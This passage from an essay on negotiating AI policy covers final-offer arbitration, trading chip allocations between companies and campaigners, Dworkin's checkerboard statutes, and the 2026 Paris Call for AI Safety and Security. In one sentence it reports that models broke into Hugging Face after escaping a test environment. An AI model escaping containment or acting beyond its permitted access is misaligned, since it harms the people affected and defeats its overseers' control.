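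Final-offer arbitration doesn't bring the sides all the way together. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in 1983 that if the two sides are unsure what the arbitrator thinks, each should still ask for more than it expects the arbitrator to favour, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a better result if it wins. If the arbitrator's view follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the best offers are about two and a half years apart. Final-offer arbitration may not produce more voluntary settlements either. In a 1992 laboratory comparison by Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie and colleagues, people failed to reach agreement at least as often under it as under ordinary arbitration.

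An arbitrator can compare a police officer's pay with pay in the next town, but an arbitrator for AI policy would have no earlier case of superintelligence to consult. The sides would have little idea what the arbitrator thought, so their offers would stay far apart. And nobody has the authority to send the United States and China to binding arbitration. Still, final-offer arbitration has some appeal for a problem with a threshold, because the arbitrator can't choose a useless half measure unless one of the sides proposes it.

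### Trading instead of halving

Two sides that disagree about several things can often do better than meeting halfway on each. After the 1967 war, Israel held the Sinai peninsula. Egypt wanted all of it back, and Israel didn't want Egyptian tanks on its border, so no border drawn across the desert would have satisfied both. In the agreements of 1978 and 1979, Egypt got the whole peninsula back and accepted strict limits on its forces there.

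Trades like this work when the sides have different priorities. Say that AI companies and campaigners disagree about how many chips companies may use to serve customers and how many they may use to improve capabilities. Each side has 100 points to divide according to how much it cares about getting its way on each issue:

| Issue | Companies | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for customers | 70 | 30 |
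| Chips for capabilities research | 30 | 70 |

Each side gets 50 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 70 if the companies get their way on customers and the campaigners get theirs on research.

Larsen and Dean propose much the same trade. They illustrate it with a company that moves most of its research chips to other work:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
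| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the two sides had negotiated over research alone, they might have cut it to 32%, halfway between 64% and zero. The company would have lost half its research and gained nothing. Under the trade, the company gives up more research but has almost three times as much computing power to sell. The campaigners get a larger cut than the midpoint would have given them, the delay that such a cap might bring, and nearly three times as much safety research.

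The trade depends on the companies caring more about customers than about research. If they valued research at 70 and customers at 30, as the campaigners do, the trade would give them only 30 points and they would be better off meeting halfway. Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI suggests research matters to it a great deal. But much of the value of research comes from staying ahead of other companies. If all of them had to make the same cut, research would be worth less to each, and the trade would be more attractive.

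Each side also needs to know that the other is keeping its part of the bargain. Under the proposal, a company logs and classifies every job that runs on its chips and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. A job counts as capabilities work if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Serving customers can also contribute to research, because companies train new models on some of the output, so Larsen and Dean record that part separately. Without such rules, a company could promise the campaigners a cut in research and then continue the same research under another name.

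A trade that is good for both sides can be bad for people who had no part in negotiating it. Someone who worries more about losing their job to today's models than about superintelligence may not welcome a deal that leads to far more use of those models.

### Laws that split a principle

Some compromises seem wrong even when both sides would gain. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a parliament divided over abortion. It could forbid abortion to women born in even years and allow it to women born in odd ones. Each side would get half of what it wanted, yet hardly anyone would accept the result. Dworkin called such laws checkerboard statutes.

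It is hard to explain what is wrong with such laws. Somebody who thinks abortion is murder should presumably prefer a law that prevents half the murders to one that prevents none. If we can rescue only some prisoners from torture, we don't leave them all there for the sake of consistency. Dworkin concluded that the objection must come from a separate value he called integrity, which requires a state to act on a single coherent set of principles towards everybody. No principle could justify treating women differently according to their year of birth. But he thought a state could reasonably give something to each group on questions of policy instead of principle, such as how to zone a town or whom to subsidize.

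The best reply appeals to democratic fairness. If 55% of citizens hold one view and 45% the other, a law that gives the majority everything leaves nearly half the country with no influence on it. A split gives each group something closer to its share. Dworkin agreed that fairness might favor checkerboard laws, but he thought integrity outweighed it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson add in *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012) that politicians who refuse to compromise leave existing law in place, and that law may be worse than the compromise by everyone's standards. Existing law mostly lets AI companies race, so a legislator who holds out for a perfectly principled law in practice helps the side that wants this to continue.

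Most compromises on AI aren't checkerboards. Whether a wait lasts 30 days or 60 is a question of degree, and a law that covers only the largest developers has a reason to leave out the rest, because their models are less dangerous. Dworkin's objection would apply to a law that required outside tests for models on public sale but exempted equally capable models that a company used internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a model can do harm before anyone sells it. If the exemption exists only because companies wouldn't accept the law without it, the law leaves people exposed to a danger just like the one it protects them from. Such a law might still be better than nothing, but its supporters should say why they accepted the exemption, so that nobody mistakes it for a judgement that internal use is safe.

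### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, most of them by video, who produced a compromise called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists that day's signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and civil society groups. Others could still sign. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

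The most important names are missing from the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

Those who signed made promises of very different strength:

| Subject | What the signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks |
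| Outside testing | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use |
| Standards | Signatories ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize |
| Test results | Signatories publish findings that aren't sensitive, in a common format |
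| Incidents | Signatories commit to sharing information and to early warnings, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for people to raise concerns |

The Paris Call sets no limit on risk, no pace for development and no dates. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, writes that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced or how much they can achieve without the United States and China. Governments also published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

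Seven weeks earlier, a larger group of governments had asked for stronger measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Some leading companies support the Paris Call, but it lets them decline outside testing as inappropriate. It also says that testing should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements".

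This is roughly what Nash's rule would predict. The companies could walk away and carry on as before, with little prospect of a ban, so the governments got a text close to what the companies were already willing to do. At the end of September, Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) reported that leading AI companies had signed a "moral" agreement at the White House to police themselves. That agreement left them with even less to fear if the talks in Paris failed.

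### First step or substitute

A weak agreement can lead to a stronger one, or it can make one less likely by letting everyone feel that they have dealt with the problem. Suppose a strong treaty would be worth 50 points and has a 20% chance of happening if nobody signs anything weaker. Signing a declaration worth 2 points by itself is then a good idea unless it lowers the treaty's chance by more than four percentage points (2 ÷ 50). If it raises the chance by four points, the declaration is worth 4 points in total. When a declaration has so little direct effect, its effect on the next agreement matters more than its contents.

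History has examples of both outcomes. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, but not to cut any chemical. The countries that adopted it also called for talks on binding limits, with 1987 as the target. They met the target with the Montreal Protocol, and later agreements turned its cuts into a complete phase-out. Alarming ozone measurements over Antarctica helped, and so did chemical companies that could sell substitutes.

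In the talks on nuclear tests early in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Instead of settling on five, the two sides banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspections, and left underground tests alone. The treaty dealt with the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but the public then lost interest, and the United States carried out well over half of all its nuclear tests after signing. A treaty against all tests didn't open for signature until 1996. The partial ban was probably still a good settlement because it ended most of the fallout, but it may have set back efforts to end testing altogether.

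The record of AI declarations so far looks more like the second case. The Paris Call cites the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. An opinion piece in Deccan Herald on the February 2025 Paris summit argued that governments should have made those voluntary commitments mandatory, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* demanded an end to "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments". A later summit in New Delhi drew official delegations from more than 80 countries. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) titled its newsletter on that summit's declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). Stanciuc reports that CeSIA also says the new Call lacks teeth.

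The Call does have two parts that governments could build on. One is the promise of shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use. This is a small piece of what the employees' letter asked for, since it would help companies to stop without setting out when they must. The other is the promise to comply with standards set by national authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have publicly made that promise, so it would be embarrassing for them to refuse if Britain, France or Japan set a strict standard for frontier models, though they could still argue about which country's authority is competent to judge a model trained in America.

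Signing was therefore reasonable for a government that wanted more, as long as it didn't treat the matter as settled. Unlike the countries that met in Vienna, the signatories set no date for negotiating anything binding. Any of the governments can set one, for instance by publishing within six months a draft standard that specifies which models need outside tests and who decides when a test is "appropriate". If none has done so within a year, the companies will have gained a reputation for cooperation in exchange for very little.
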